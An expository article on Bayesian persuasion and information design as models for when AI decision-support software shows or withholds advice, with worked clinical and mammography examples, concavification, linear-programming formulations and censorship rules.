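# Bayesian persuasion and information design as models of AI advice policies

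## The sender, the receiver and the advice rule

Bayesian persuasion, also called information design, is a branch of economic theory about how a sender can influence a receiver's decision by choosing what information the receiver gets. The sender acts only by fixing a rule in advance for what the receiver will see in which circumstances, without payments, threats or the power to overrule the receiver. The receiver knows the rule and draws the correct conclusions from what they see. The standard examples are prosecutors, schools and lobbyists, but the theory also applies to AI decision support, whose builders have to choose when the software should show its advice and when it should show nothing.

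Some hospital software already makes this choice patient by patient. *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* reports on a model that estimates each patient's risk of delirium, an acute state of confusion. The ward overview shows a red icon beside patients whose estimate is in the 95th percentile or above, a yellow icon beside those between the 85th and 94th, and nothing beside the rest. Staff can click the empty cell to read the patient's data, so the system does not strictly withhold anything. But a nurse who only glances at the overview sees a warning for some patients and none for most.

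Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a similar arrangement at 12 German breast-screening sites. The software tags mammograms "normal" if it rates them as highly unsuspicious. It raises an alert when a radiologist has cleared an image that the software rates as highly suspicious, and it adds nothing to the remaining images.

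Other researchers have tried to design the choice of when to advise. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that aims to advise only when advice is likely to help. The algorithm in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) makes a recommendation only when a model predicts that the person will probably accept it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate from data where disclosure would reduce people's errors.

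These rules affect decisions only by changing the probability the person has in mind when deciding. They don't change the patient's condition or the burden on the nurse of acting.

### Beliefs and thresholds

The state is the unknown fact on which the right decision depends, such as whether a woman has breast cancer. A signal is anything the receiver observes from the system, including silence. The prior is the receiver's probability for the state before any signal arrives, and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the probability after the signal.

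The German screening data allow a worked update. The software computed its tag for every woman but displayed it only in its own image viewer, which radiologists were free to use or ignore. The examinations to count are the 201,079 that neither radiologist reported through that viewer, because there the tag had less chance to influence which cancers the radiologists found. Screening found cancer in 1,202 of these women, about 6 in 1,000, which is a reasonable prior for someone who has not yet looked at the images. The software gave the "normal" tag to 25 of the 1,202 women with cancer (2.1%) and to 107,139 of the 199,877 others (53.6%). So, for a woman with the tag,

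$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{tag}) = \dfrac{0.021 \times 0.006}{0.021 \times 0.006 + 0.536 \times 0.994} \approx 0.00023.$

The tag lowered the probability from about 1 in 170 to about 1 in 4,300. The second figure is a little too low, since the counts leave out cancers that both radiologists missed. Vara, which makes the software, employs some of the study's authors.

The receiver's decision depends only on whether the posterior reaches the action threshold, the lowest probability at which the receiver is willing to act. Suppose acting brings a gain $G$ if the state holds and a loss $L$ if it does not, both relative to doing nothing. At probability $p$, acting is at least as good as doing nothing when $pG \geq (1-p)L$, so the threshold is $L/(G+L)$. If the gain from catching a cancer is nine times the loss from a needless recall, the threshold is 0.1.

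In the German study, about 15% of the women radiologists recalled had cancer. If the radiologists judged the odds correctly and applied a single threshold to every recall, that threshold was at most about 15%, because the average probability among the recalled women cannot be below it. Both 1 in 170 and 1 in 4,300 are far below that, so the "normal" tag alone does not determine whether a woman is recalled. It sets the probability the radiologist starts from when she reads the images, and perhaps affects how carefully she looks. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with the tag, 30 seconds for those with neither tag nor alert, and 99 seconds for those with an alert. Part of that gap probably comes from the images, since clean ones are quicker to read with or without a tag.

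Most decision-support models produce a score, which is finer than a tag and estimates the probability that the state holds. A score is calibrated if it matches frequencies, so that the state holds in 70% of the cases scored 0.7. A receiver who sees a calibrated score and has no information of her own should adopt it as her posterior. But a calibrated score can still be useless. A system that gave every woman at the German sites a score of 0.006 would be close to perfectly calibrated, but it would not distinguish one woman from another.

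### Where the theory comes from

The mathematics goes back to work by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler on repeated games in which one player knows more than the other. The theory took its present shape around 2010. *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010) models a sender that holds "prospects", each with some profit for the sender and some relevance to the receiver. The receiver sees only a signal about the prospect, and accepts if the relevance she infers exceeds what she gives up by accepting. The sender typically earns most by disclosing part of what it knows.

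*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) puts the problem in general form and uses a courtroom as its running example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both errors equally, so her action threshold is a 0.5 probability of guilt. Both start from a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. Even though the judge knows he wants a conviction, a well-chosen investigation wins him more convictions than one that uncovers the whole truth.

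Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, extended the frame to several receivers who also react to one another. They distinguish a literal use of the theory from a metaphorical one. In the literal use, the designer is real, for example a software company that sets the cut-offs for its alerts. In the metaphorical use, an analyst imagines a designer to find out which outcomes any arrangement of information could produce. Both uses are relevant to AI advice. A hospital may want to know which rule its supplier would choose, or the worst outcome any rule could produce. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, reviewed the field, including applications from bank stress tests to routing software.

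### The order of moves

An advice rule, which economists call a signaling scheme, fixes which signal goes out in which case. One that always shows the score is full disclosure. One that either shows the true score or shows nothing is a show-or-withhold rule. The delirium overview is slightly different again, since its icons report bands of risk instead of the score. Put in terms of AI advice, the sequence that Kamenica sets out is this:

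1. The sender chooses an advice rule.
2. The receiver learns which rule the sender chose.
3. Chance draws the state, say whether this patient is ill.
4. The rule produces a signal for this case.
5. The receiver sees the signal and updates from prior to posterior.
6. The receiver picks the action that is best for her at that posterior.

The AI's advice can depend on the state even though the AI does not know whether the patient is ill. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a doctor who does not know the patient's condition but can order a diagnostic test, as precise as she wants, whose result depends on it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also redefine the state as the most informative finding the sender could obtain. For an AI system that finding is the score, so choosing an advice rule amounts to choosing how much of the score to blur or withhold.

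The first two steps assume commitment, meaning that the sender fixes the rule beforehand and cannot depart from it, and the receiver knows the rule. Without commitment, the sender would be tempted to depart from the rule case by case. A prosecutor with a weak result would rather report a strong one, and a judge who expected this would stop believing strong results.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption by listing institutions that come close to satisfying it. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone, and courts require prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused. A school's grading policy is another example. Kamenica points out that it hardly matters whether the school already knows each student's ability when it sets the policy, provided the student population is large and everyone knows how ability translates into grades.

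The model also suits software, at least in assuming that the sender keeps to the rule, since a cut-off in the code applies to every patient until someone changes it. It is less clear that the receiver knows the rule. The Korean hospitals in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* tried to address this by training all general-ward staff to interpret the software's risk score before it went live. The software alerts nurses and physicians when the score reaches 90. *Explainable Information Design* (2025) raises two doubts about the standard model: people may have trouble understanding complicated signals, and it is unclear how a sender could credibly commit to a rule with a random element, such as showing a particular score in three cases out of seven. The doubt about randomness matters less for AI scores. Kamenica notes that the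 sender loses nothing by using only rules without randomness when the state varies continuously and the receiver has a limited number of actions, and a finely graded score is close to continuous.

### Other ways to influence a decision

According to Kamenica, one can influence people's behaviour by changing their incentives with payments or threats, changing the technology to make the desired act easier, or changing what they know. A hospital that wanted more delirium checks could penalise wards for missed cases, add an on-screen button that orders the check, or change the rule for the icons. Only the last of these is persuasion in the economists' sense. The Korean system is a fairly pure example because the hospitals did not mandate a response to an alert, so a score of 90 gave staff new information without changing their options.

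Economists modelled strategic communication long before 2010, and those models differ from Bayesian persuasion mainly in how far the sender can bind itself. In cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled in 1982, the sender learns the state and can then say anything without penalty, so the receiver believes a message only to the extent that the sender has no reason to lie. In models of checkable evidence, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, the sender must tell the truth but may leave some of it out. Bergemann and Morris attribute the difference between cheap talk and information design to timing, because the cheap-talk sender chooses its message after learning the state, whereas the information designer sets the rule before the state is determined.

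Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full commitment allows the same outcomes as a game in which the sender publicly chooses an investigation, sees the result in private and may conceal some or all of it, so long as whatever he reports is verifiable. They also prove that no other communication game, including cheap talk, gives the sender a larger gain than commitment does. The committed sender is therefore a useful worst case for anyone who worries about manipulative advice, even where real commitment is weak.

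### What an honest signal is

People who call AI advice honest may mean that it contains no false statement about the case, that the probabilities it states are calibrated, or that a receiver who knows the advice rule can and does draw the correct inference from the advice. An invented example shows how advice can be honest in one sense but not another.

Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when two laboratory tests are both positive. Each test is positive in half of all patients, independently of the other, so 25 patients in 100 are ill. The software can display only one result. It displays a positive one whenever there is one, choosing at random if both are positive. Every result it displays is true. It displays a positive result for 75 patients in 100, of whom 25 are ill, so a doctor who knows the rule and sees a positive result puts the probability of disease at one third. A doctor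 who wrongly assumes that the software picked a test without looking at the results puts it at one half, because the other test is positive half the time. If the action threshold is 0.4, the second doctor treats the patient and the first does not.

Suppose the software adds the sentence "Half of all patients with this positive result have the disease." This is also true, but only a third of the patients for whom the sentence appears are ill, so it is badly calibrated as a probability for those patients. Choosing which cases to show by the score alone does not harm the calibration of the visible scores, but choosing by any other information can.

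Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study software that picks out a few true facts about a case for a person to read. They call readers sophisticated if they take the selection rule into account and naive if they take the displayed facts at face value, and they expect real people to be a mixture. They model a designer and a reader who have the same goal, but note in a footnote that a designer with a different goal could deceive readers by leaving out the most relevant facts, without misstating any.

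Uncalibrated probabilities can still lead to correct decisions. If a system displays "0.9" for a group of patients of whom 60% are ill, a ward that knows the system's record reads "0.9" as 0.6 and decides correctly.

The theory uses the sense in which the receiver infers correctly from a known rule. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender's choice of rule settles what each message means, so the label is arbitrary, and "0.9", a red icon and a blank cell are all signals sent in certain cases. The sender must send whatever the rule prescribes. Given that, the receiver's posterior is calibrated, though the number on the screen is not necessarily. As Kamenica notes, the state should hold in 60% of all the cases in which the receiver held a probability of 0.6. The same applies to the blank cell on the delirium overview. A nurse who knows the cut-offs should lower her estimate for that patient,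 and the theory assumes that she does.

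## How far a committed sender can move a decision

A receiver who knows the advice rule and applies Bayes' rule ends up with calibrated beliefs, so no advice rule can raise her estimate in some cases without lowering it in others. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients at a clinic have a disease, so the doctor's prior is 0.3. If a signal raises her probability to 0.6 for 40 of the patients, then 24 of those 40 are ill. The other 60 include only the remaining 6 ill patients, so her probability for them must be 0.1.

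The same holds for any number of signals. If $P(s)$ is the share of patients for whom the software sends signal $s$, then

$\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{ill} \mid s) = \sum_s P(\text{ill and } s) = P(\text{ill}).$

The posteriors must average to the prior, a property Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. They also prove the converse, that for any Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors, some advice rule produces it, and their proof shows how to construct the rule. Write $\mu_0$ for the prior probability of illness, and suppose the sender wants the posterior $\mu$ to occur in a share $\tau$ of cases. It should send the matching signal for an ill patient with probability $\mu\tau/\mu_0$ and for a well patient with probability $(1-\mu)\tau/(1-\mu_0)$. With a prior of 0.3, producing a posterior of 0.6 in 40% of cases requires probabilities of 0.8 and about 0.23. Out of 100 patients, the sender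 then sends the signal for 24 ill patients and 16 well ones, so the posterior is 24/40, or 0.6.

This makes the sender's problem much simpler. It can pick any posteriors that average 0.3 and work out the rule afterwards.

### The clinic example

Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example has the same numbers as the clinic. The doctor takes the place of the judge, with the same action threshold of 0.5, and the software supplier takes the place of the prosecutor. The supplier earns a fee for each treatment, so it wants the doctor to treat everyone, ill or not. Assume for now that the software detects illness without error.

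If the software shows nothing, the doctor treats none of the 100 patients, because each has a 0.3 probability of being ill, which is below her threshold. Under full disclosure she treats the 30 ill patients. But the supplier can get her to treat 60. The software recommends treatment for all 30 ill patients and for three in seven of the 70 well ones, picked at random, which adds 30 more. Half of the patients with a recommendation are ill, so the doctor's posterior for them is 0.5 and she treats them. She knows that the other 40 are well. Treating the 60 is a correct response to what she sees, even though she knows that only 30 patients are ill and that the supplier designed the rule to sell treatments.

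At exactly 0.5 the doctor is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the sender prefers. This assumption has little effect on the result. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) retells the courtroom story with a prior of one third and has the prosecutor claim guilt for "just under half" of the innocent defendants. The judge then strictly prefers to convict when the prosecutor claims guilt, and does so in just under two thirds of cases. Similarly, the supplier could recommend treatment for 29 well patients instead of 30 and lose only one sale.

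No rule can do better than 60. The doctor treats a patient only if her posterior is at least 0.5, and the posteriors of the patients she does not treat cannot be below zero. If she treats a share $q$ of patients, the average posterior is therefore at least $0.5q$. It also has to equal 0.3, so $q$ is at most 0.6. For any prior $\mu_0$ and action threshold $t$, the same argument gives

$q \leq \dfrac{\mu_0}{t}$

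whenever the prior is below the threshold. (If it is above, the receiver acts in every case without advice, and a sender who wants action should leave her alone.) To reach the limit, the sender recommends action in every case where the state holds, and adds $(1-t)/t$ other cases for each of them. A doctor with a threshold of 0.9 will accept only one well patient for every nine ill ones, so the supplier can raise her treatments from 30 to 33. At a threshold of 0.4 it can get 75.

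The limit applies to everything the receiver learns, whoever supplies it. In the German mammography data the prior was about 0.006. A radiologist with a threshold of 0.1 who judges the odds correctly cannot recall more than 6% of the women, whatever the images and the software show her.

The same arithmetic applies to a sender that wants less action. Suppose the prior probability of illness is 0.6, so the doctor would treat everyone, and the insurer that runs the software wants to pay for as few treatments as possible. The doctor withholds treatment if she thinks the patient is at least as likely to be well as ill. The software can therefore advise against treatment for all 40 well patients and 40 of the 60 ill ones, and she will follow the advice. The insurer then pays for 20 treatments instead of 100.

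Under the supplier's best rule in the original clinic, every ill patient gets treated. This could mislead an auditor, because a hospital that checked the software only for missed cases would find none. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the general result that when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is the right one. If the rule left some ill patients out of the recommended group, the supplier could add them, which would bring in more fees and make the recommendation more credible.

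### An AI that makes mistakes

Real software cannot identify ill patients with certainty. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of ill patients and 90% of well ones. Of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, it then flags 27 who are ill and 7 who are well. A flag therefore corresponds to a calibrated score of 27/34, or about 0.79, and no flag to a score of 3/66, or about 0.045.

The supplier can still add unflagged patients to the group it recommends, but the flagged group already includes some well patients. It can add 22 of the 66 unflagged patients, which lowers the average score to 0.5 and makes a group of 56, of whom 28 are ill. If the software is right only 70% of the time, it flags 21 ill patients and 21 well ones. Their average score is already 0.5, and adding anyone else would take it below the threshold, so the doctor treats 42 patients whether or not the supplier pools.

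| The AI is right for | Patients treated per 100 if the doctor sees every finding | Patients treated per 100 under the supplier's best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 34 | 56 |
| 80% | 38 | 50 |
| 70% | 42 | 42 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

When the doctor sees every finding, a less accurate AI leads to more treatments, because it produces more false alarms and she still does best to act on them. This holds until accuracy falls to 70%. Below that, a flag no longer raises her estimated probability of disease to 0.5, the level at which she treats, and no way of disclosing the AI's findings changes her decisions. As accuracy falls, the supplier also has less scope to increase treatments by choosing what the doctor sees. A supplier that wants to sell treatments therefore has good reason to build an accurate model, but not to show the doctor everything it finds.

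If an AI makes errors, Bayes plausibility does not guarantee that it can produce a given set of posteriors. Posteriors of 0 for 40 patients and 0.5 for 60 average to 0.3, but the software with 90% accuracy cannot produce them, because it cannot identify a group of patients in which nobody is ill. If it sends the same signal for cases with different scores, a receiver who knows the rule ends up with the average of those scores. Every posterior is therefore an average of scores, so the overall mean stays at 0.3 and the posteriors can be no more spread out than the scores.

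Statisticians call such a distribution a mean-preserving contraction of the distribution of scores. Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, give the exact condition. Let $G(m)$ be the share of cases with a score of at most $m$, and $F(m)$ the share with a posterior of at most $m$. Then $F$ is a mean-preserving contraction of $G$ if

$\int_0^x F(m)\,dm \leq \int_0^x G(m)\,dm \quad \text{for every } x \text{ between 0 and 1, with equality at } x = 1.$

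The integral up to $x$ is the average amount by which cases fall short of $x$, counting those above $x$ as zero. The 90% AI gives no score below 0.04, so the right side is 0 at $x = 0.04$. If 40 patients had a posterior of 0, the left side would be 0.016 and the condition would fail. The supplier's best rule gives 44 patients a posterior of 0.045 and 56 a posterior of 0.5. At $x = 0.5$ the left side is 0.20 and the right side 0.30, and the condition holds there and at every other $x$.

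Curello and Sinander credit Anton Kolotilin with showing, in 2018, that a sender can produce every contraction of the distribution of the AI's scores and no other distribution. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, characterise the possible distributions using Blackwell's theorem, a 1950s result on when one source of information is better than another for every user. If the AI knows the state, its scores are all 0 or 1, and every distribution that averages to the prior is a contraction of them, so Bayes plausibility is again the only condition.

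Most models produce many scores. Suppose the clinic's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, which again gives a mean of 0.3. A doctor who sees the scores treats patients who score 0.5 or more, a sixth of the total. The supplier does best if the software hides the scores and displays "treat" for everyone who scores 0.4 or more, since the average in that group is 0.5. The doctor then treats a third of the patients, twice as many as under full disclosure but well short of the 60% that the prior and the threshold alone would allow.

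The recipe works for any set of scores. The supplier ranks the patients and flags them from the top down until the group's average score falls to the threshold. No larger group would meet the threshold, because the top-ranked patients have the highest average of any group their size. With finely graded scores, the result looks like an ordinary alert with a lower cut-off than the doctor would have chosen, so an outsider could not recognise the supplier's motive from the form of the rule.

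### The value curve

The supplier's aim is simple, and other aims need a more general method. This method starts from the value curve, which gives the sender's expected payoff at each posterior probability the receiver might hold. The supplier's value curve is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards, if each treatment earns it 1. Since the receiver's action depends only on her posterior, the sender's payoff from a rule is the average height of the value curve at the posteriors the rule produces.

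With two posteriors, the sender's average payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line joining their points on the value curve. In the clinic, this line runs from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. The best rule for any prior can be found from the lowest concave curve that never falls below the value curve, which economists call the concavification. (A concave curve bends downwards, so a line between two of its points never rises above it.) The height of the concavification at the prior is the highest payoff the sender can get. Where the concavification is a straight line above the value curve, the best posteriors are the points where that line touches the value curve. In the clinic, the concavification is $2p$ up to 0.5 and 1 from there on.

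Kamenica recounts that Aumann and Maschler developed this method in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American tactics at arms talks might give the Russians information about the American arsenal.

The shape of the value curve determines how much the sender should reveal. Suppose the doctor orders hours of monitoring in proportion to the probability of disease, up to ten hours if she is certain, instead of making a yes-or-no choice. Her average order is three hours a patient under any rule, because the average probability is always 0.3. If the supplier earns a flat fee per hour, its value curve is a straight line and it has no reason to prefer one rule over another.

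Now suppose the hospital pays only for the first five hours. The value curve rises until the probability reaches 0.5 and is flat after that, which makes it concave. If the software discloses nothing, every patient gets three hours and the supplier earns its fee on all three. Under full disclosure, the 30 ill patients get ten hours each, but the hospital pays for only five, so the supplier earns a fee on an average of 1.5 hours per patient. Spreading the posteriors out moves some of them onto the flat part of the curve, where a higher probability adds nothing to the fee. Disclosing nothing is therefore best for the supplier, as it is for any sender with a concave value curve.

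If the hospital pays only for the hours after the fifth, the curve is flat up to 0.5 and then rises, so it is convex. The supplier earns nothing if it stays silent, and full disclosure gets it the largest fee it can earn, on 1.5 hours per patient. A sender who wants exactly what the doctor in the treatment example wants also has a convex curve, since her payoff is zero up to the threshold and rises from there, so she should show every score.

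The supplier that wants treatments has a value curve with a single step. The curve is neither convex nor concave, and for such curves the best rule usually pools some cases and separates others. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with a mixed curve gains from persuasion if there is information the sender would want to share and the receiver's choice doesn't change when her probability moves slightly away from the prior. The clinic satisfies both conditions. The supplier would like the doctor to learn of every case of illness, and it loses nothing if she learns that a patient is certainly well, because she was not going to treat that patient anyway.

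Curello and Sinander show that when a sender's curve becomes more convex, in a sense they define, the sender never switches to a strictly less informative rule. The new rule need not be more informative, since each rule may reveal something the other hides. For an AI with only two possible scores, they show that the new rule is more informative. They also discuss curves that are convex at low probabilities and concave at high ones, for which Kolotilin showed that a sender can do best by revealing everything below a cut-off and pooling everything above it.

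With two AI scores, concavification gives the exact answer if one draws the curve only between them. The line from 0.045 to 0.5 then has a height of 0.56 at the prior, which matches the table. With more than two scores, concavification gives only an upper bound, as Kamenica and Gentzkow show. In the clinic with evenly spread scores, the bound is 60% but the best rule reaches 33%, because reaching 60% would require a large group of patients with a score of 0. In such cases one has to use the contraction condition directly or compute the best rule numerically.

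### Why a recommendation is enough

In the clinic example the software displays one of two messages, and the supplier could not do better with more. If a rule uses many signals, the doctor's posterior is at least 0.5 after each signal that leads her to treat, so the average of those posteriors is too. If the software replaced all those signals with the word "treat", she would still treat the same patients. The argument extends to any number of actions. An action that is best at each of several posteriors is also best at their average, because expected payoffs are linear in probabilities. A sender therefore needs at most one signal per action, and the signal can name the action.

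It follows that the best rule is the solution to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. In Dughmi and Xu's version, $\lambda_\theta$ is the probability of state $\theta$, $s_i(\theta)$ and $r_i(\theta)$ are the payoffs of sender and receiver if the receiver takes action $i$ in that state, and the unknowns are the probabilities $\varphi(\theta, i)$ of recommending action $i$ in state $\theta$:

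$\text{maximise } \sum_\theta \sum_i \lambda_\theta\, \varphi(\theta, i)\, s_i(\theta)$

$\text{subject to } \sum_\theta \lambda_\theta\, \varphi(\theta, i)\,[r_i(\theta) - r_j(\theta)] \geq 0 \text{ for all } i, j,$

$\sum_i \varphi(\theta, i) = 1 \text{ for every } \theta, \text{ and } \varphi(\theta, i) \geq 0.$

The middle constraint requires that when the software recommends action $i$, no other action $j$ would give the receiver more on average, so the recommendation is worth following. The other constraints only ensure that the $\varphi(\theta, i)$ are probabilities.

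For the clinic, let $x$ be the probability that the software recommends treatment for an ill patient and $y$ the probability for a well one. The supplier maximises the overall probability of treatment, $0.3x + 0.7y$. The doctor follows a recommendation to treat if $0.3x \geq 0.7y$. She then also follows a recommendation not to treat, since she would not have treated without advice. The solution is $x = 1$ and $y = 3/7$. For an AI that errs, the same method applies with the AI's scores in place of the patients' true states. With 90% accuracy the supplier maximises $0.34x + 0.66y$, where $x$ now refers to flagged patients and $y$ to unflagged ones. The doctor gains 0.29 on average from treating a flagged patient and loses 0.45 from treating an unflagged one, so the constraint is roughly $0.10x \geq 0.30y$. The software recommends treatment for every flagged patient and a third of the others,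 which matches the earlier result.

The program is more useful when there are several actions and no simple graph. Dughmi and Xu give an example with a financial adviser and two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to have low, moderate or high short-term returns, worth 0, slightly more than 1, or 2. Only moderate stocks do well in the long term. The investor cares about the short term and the adviser about the long term. The investor ends up with a moderate stock a third of the time with either full information or none. The adviser's best rule is to recommend the moderate stock if there is exactly one, and otherwise to pick at random. The investor follows the advice because a moderate stock pays slightly more than 1, while the other stock, equally likely to be low or high, pays 1 on average. Under this rule, the investor ends up with a moderate stock five times in nine.

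The calculation can become hard when there are many actions. If the payoffs of different treatments vary independently, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of treatments. Dughmi and Xu find an efficient exact method for when all the actions have the same distribution of payoffs. When the distributions differ, they prove that calculating the sender's highest expected payoff exactly is intractable in general, though a sender can come close if receivers accept recommendations very slightly worse than their best option. For a yes-or-no decision based on a single score, the ranking recipe still gives the answer.

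### What the receiver gets

Suppose that treating a patient whose probability of disease is $p$ is worth $p - 0.5$ to the doctor, and not treating is worth 0. Under full disclosure she treats the 30 ill patients and gains 0.5 on each, an average of 0.15 over all 100. Under the supplier's best rule she also treats 30 of the well patients and loses 0.5 on each, so her average payoff is 0. She would do as well with no software, treating nobody, even though the software can detect exactly who is ill.

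A receiver who understands the rule can always ignore the signal and do what she would have done anyway, so on average advice cannot leave her worse off than no advice. But the thirty healthy patients who receive a treatment they do not need would have been better off in a clinic without the software.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same result for a firm that decides what a customer can learn from a product trial. Under the firm's best trial, people who don't buy are certain that the product is not for them, and those who do buy find it barely worth buying. The firm captures all the benefit customers could have gained from the information. In *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021), the sender is a decision maker, such as a lender, that keeps its scoring rule secret but recommends steps applicants can take, such as paying off debt. When the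 lender uses its best recommendations, neither side is worse off in expectation, and the lender can be much better off.

The doctor loses less from the supplier's rule when the AI is less accurate. If she sees every finding, her average payoff is 0.15 with a perfect AI, 0.10 at 90% accuracy, 0.05 at 80% and 0 at 70%. At 70%, the AI leads her to treat 42 patients she would otherwise have left untreated, but she is no better off. Under the supplier's best rule, her payoff is 0 at every level of accuracy. If the supplier improved the model from 70% to 100% accuracy, she would treat 60 patients instead of 42 and gain nothing, because the supplier would use each improvement to add well patients to the group recommended for treatment until she was again indifferent between treating and not treating.

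Requiring the software to display calibrated probabilities would not protect her either. The supplier can present its best rule as a score, with "0" for 40 patients and "0.5" for the other 60, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study a designer who must give a decision-maker probabilities that are calibrated up to a small permitted error. The decision-maker takes these probabilities at face value. If the permitted error is zero, this is the standard persuasion problem. Otherwise, the designer's best predictions overstate high true probabilities, understate low ones, and are calibrated in between.

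In the clinic, a small calibration error helps the supplier a lot. Feng and Tang measure this error as the average gap between the displayed probability and the true frequency. If the permitted gap is 0.05, the software can display "0.5" for 70 patients, of whom 30 are ill. A doctor who believes the number treats all 70, and her average payoff is −0.05, which is worse than with no software. Her loss equals the permitted error. This is consistent with an established result, cited by Feng and Tang, that people who act on nearly calibrated predictions as if they were exact lose no more than the calibration error, compared with a fixed policy such as treating nobody.

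The doctor loses here because she takes the displayed number at face value. A doctor who worked out the true frequency from the rule would not lose. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people who receive it, the likely reason is that those people are not fully rational. A hospital can check for such harm by comparing decisions made with and without the software. In the model, the software can be worthless to the doctor but cannot make her decisions worse on average, so if it does, at least one of the model's assumptions about her is wrong.

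## What silence tells the receiver

When a rule either shows or withholds a score, a blank screen looks the same for every withheld score, so a receiver who knows the rule responds to the average of those scores.

In the clinic where 30 of 100 patients are ill, the supplier got the doctor to treat 60 patients by also recommending treatment for 30 well ones. It could get the same result without recommending anything, by having the software display "well" for 40 of the well patients and nothing for everyone else. Half of the patients with a blank screen are ill, so the doctor treats them all. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) shows that, in a case with two states and two actions, a fully committed sender conveys the same amount of information whether it can send any message or can only tell the truth or stay silent.

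### An example with evenly spread scores

Suppose a tool's scores are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a doctor treats a patient if the expected score is at least 0.6. Treating is worth the score minus 0.6 to her, and not treating is worth 0. The supplier again wants as many treatments as possible.

If the software shows every score, the doctor treats the 40% of patients who score 0.6 or more. Their average score is 0.8, so she gains an average of 0.2 on each of them, or 0.08 per patient overall. If the software shows nothing, every patient has an expected score of 0.5 and she treats nobody.

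Now suppose the software shows only the scores below 0.2. The hidden scores run from 0.2 to 1 and average 0.6, so the doctor treats every patient whose screen is blank, who make up 80% of all patients. She still gains 0.08 from the patients who score above 0.6, but she loses as much on those between 0.2 and 0.6, so her payoff is 0, the same as with no software.

Under this rule, the doctor knows what a blank screen means, but she cannot tell a hidden score of 0.25 from one of 0.95. An auditor might even think the tool is cautious, since every score it displays is calibrated and is a reason not to treat.

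Kamenica uses the same evenly spread scores, but with an arbitrary threshold, to illustrate a graphical method of finding the best rule. When the threshold $t$ is between 0.5 and 1, the supplier hides every score above $2t-1$, and the doctor treats a share $2(1-t)$ of patients, twice as many as under full disclosure.

### Censorship rules

The supplier's rule shows every score below a cut-off and hides every score above it. Economists call this upper censorship. The best cut-off depends on the distribution of scores, but *Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022) shows that if the value curve is S-shaped, meaning convex up to some point and concave after it, some version of upper censorship is best for every distribution. If the curve has any other shape, a different rule does better for at least one distribution.

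Their argument for the first half works by comparing the sender with an imaginary one whose value curve is never lower. In the example, the real supplier earns 0 below a posterior of 0.6 and 1 from there on. Let the imaginary supplier earn 0 up to a posterior of 0.2 and $(p-0.2)/0.4$ at any posterior $p$ above that. This is 1 at $p = 0.6$ and more than 1 beyond it, so the imaginary supplier never earns less than the real one. Its curve is convex, so its best rule is full disclosure, which earns it

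$\int_{0.2}^{1} \dfrac{p-0.2}{0.4}\,dp = 0.8.$

No rule can earn the real supplier more than 0.8, then, and hiding the scores above 0.2 earns it exactly that.

A value curve with a single step is an extreme case of an S-shaped curve, in which the supplier knows the doctor's threshold. If the supplier knows only how thresholds vary among doctors, the value curve is the share of doctors who would treat at each posterior, and it is S-shaped when the thresholds cluster around one typical value. For example, if the density of thresholds is $6t(1-t)$, which peaks at 0.5, the share who treat at posterior $p$ is $3p^2 - 2p^3$. With evenly spread scores, half of all decisions end in treatment whether the software shows every score or none. The supplier does best to hide the scores above 0.25. The average score behind a blank screen is then 0.625, at which 68% of doctors treat, and 52.6% of all decisions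 end in treatment.

The cut-off of 0.25 balances two effects that Kolotilin and colleagues identify. If the supplier raised it slightly, the software would reveal the lowest scores it now hides, and fewer doctors would treat those patients. But the average of the remaining hidden scores would rise, so slightly more doctors would treat the patients whose scores stayed hidden.

Kolotilin and colleagues also show that the sender reveals less when receivers become more willing to act. In the example with a single known threshold, the supplier shows every score below 0.6 to a doctor with a threshold of 0.8, only those below 0.2 to a doctor with a threshold of 0.6, and none to a doctor with a threshold of 0.5. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) notes that, for S-shaped curves in general, the best cut-off is also zero for some distributions.

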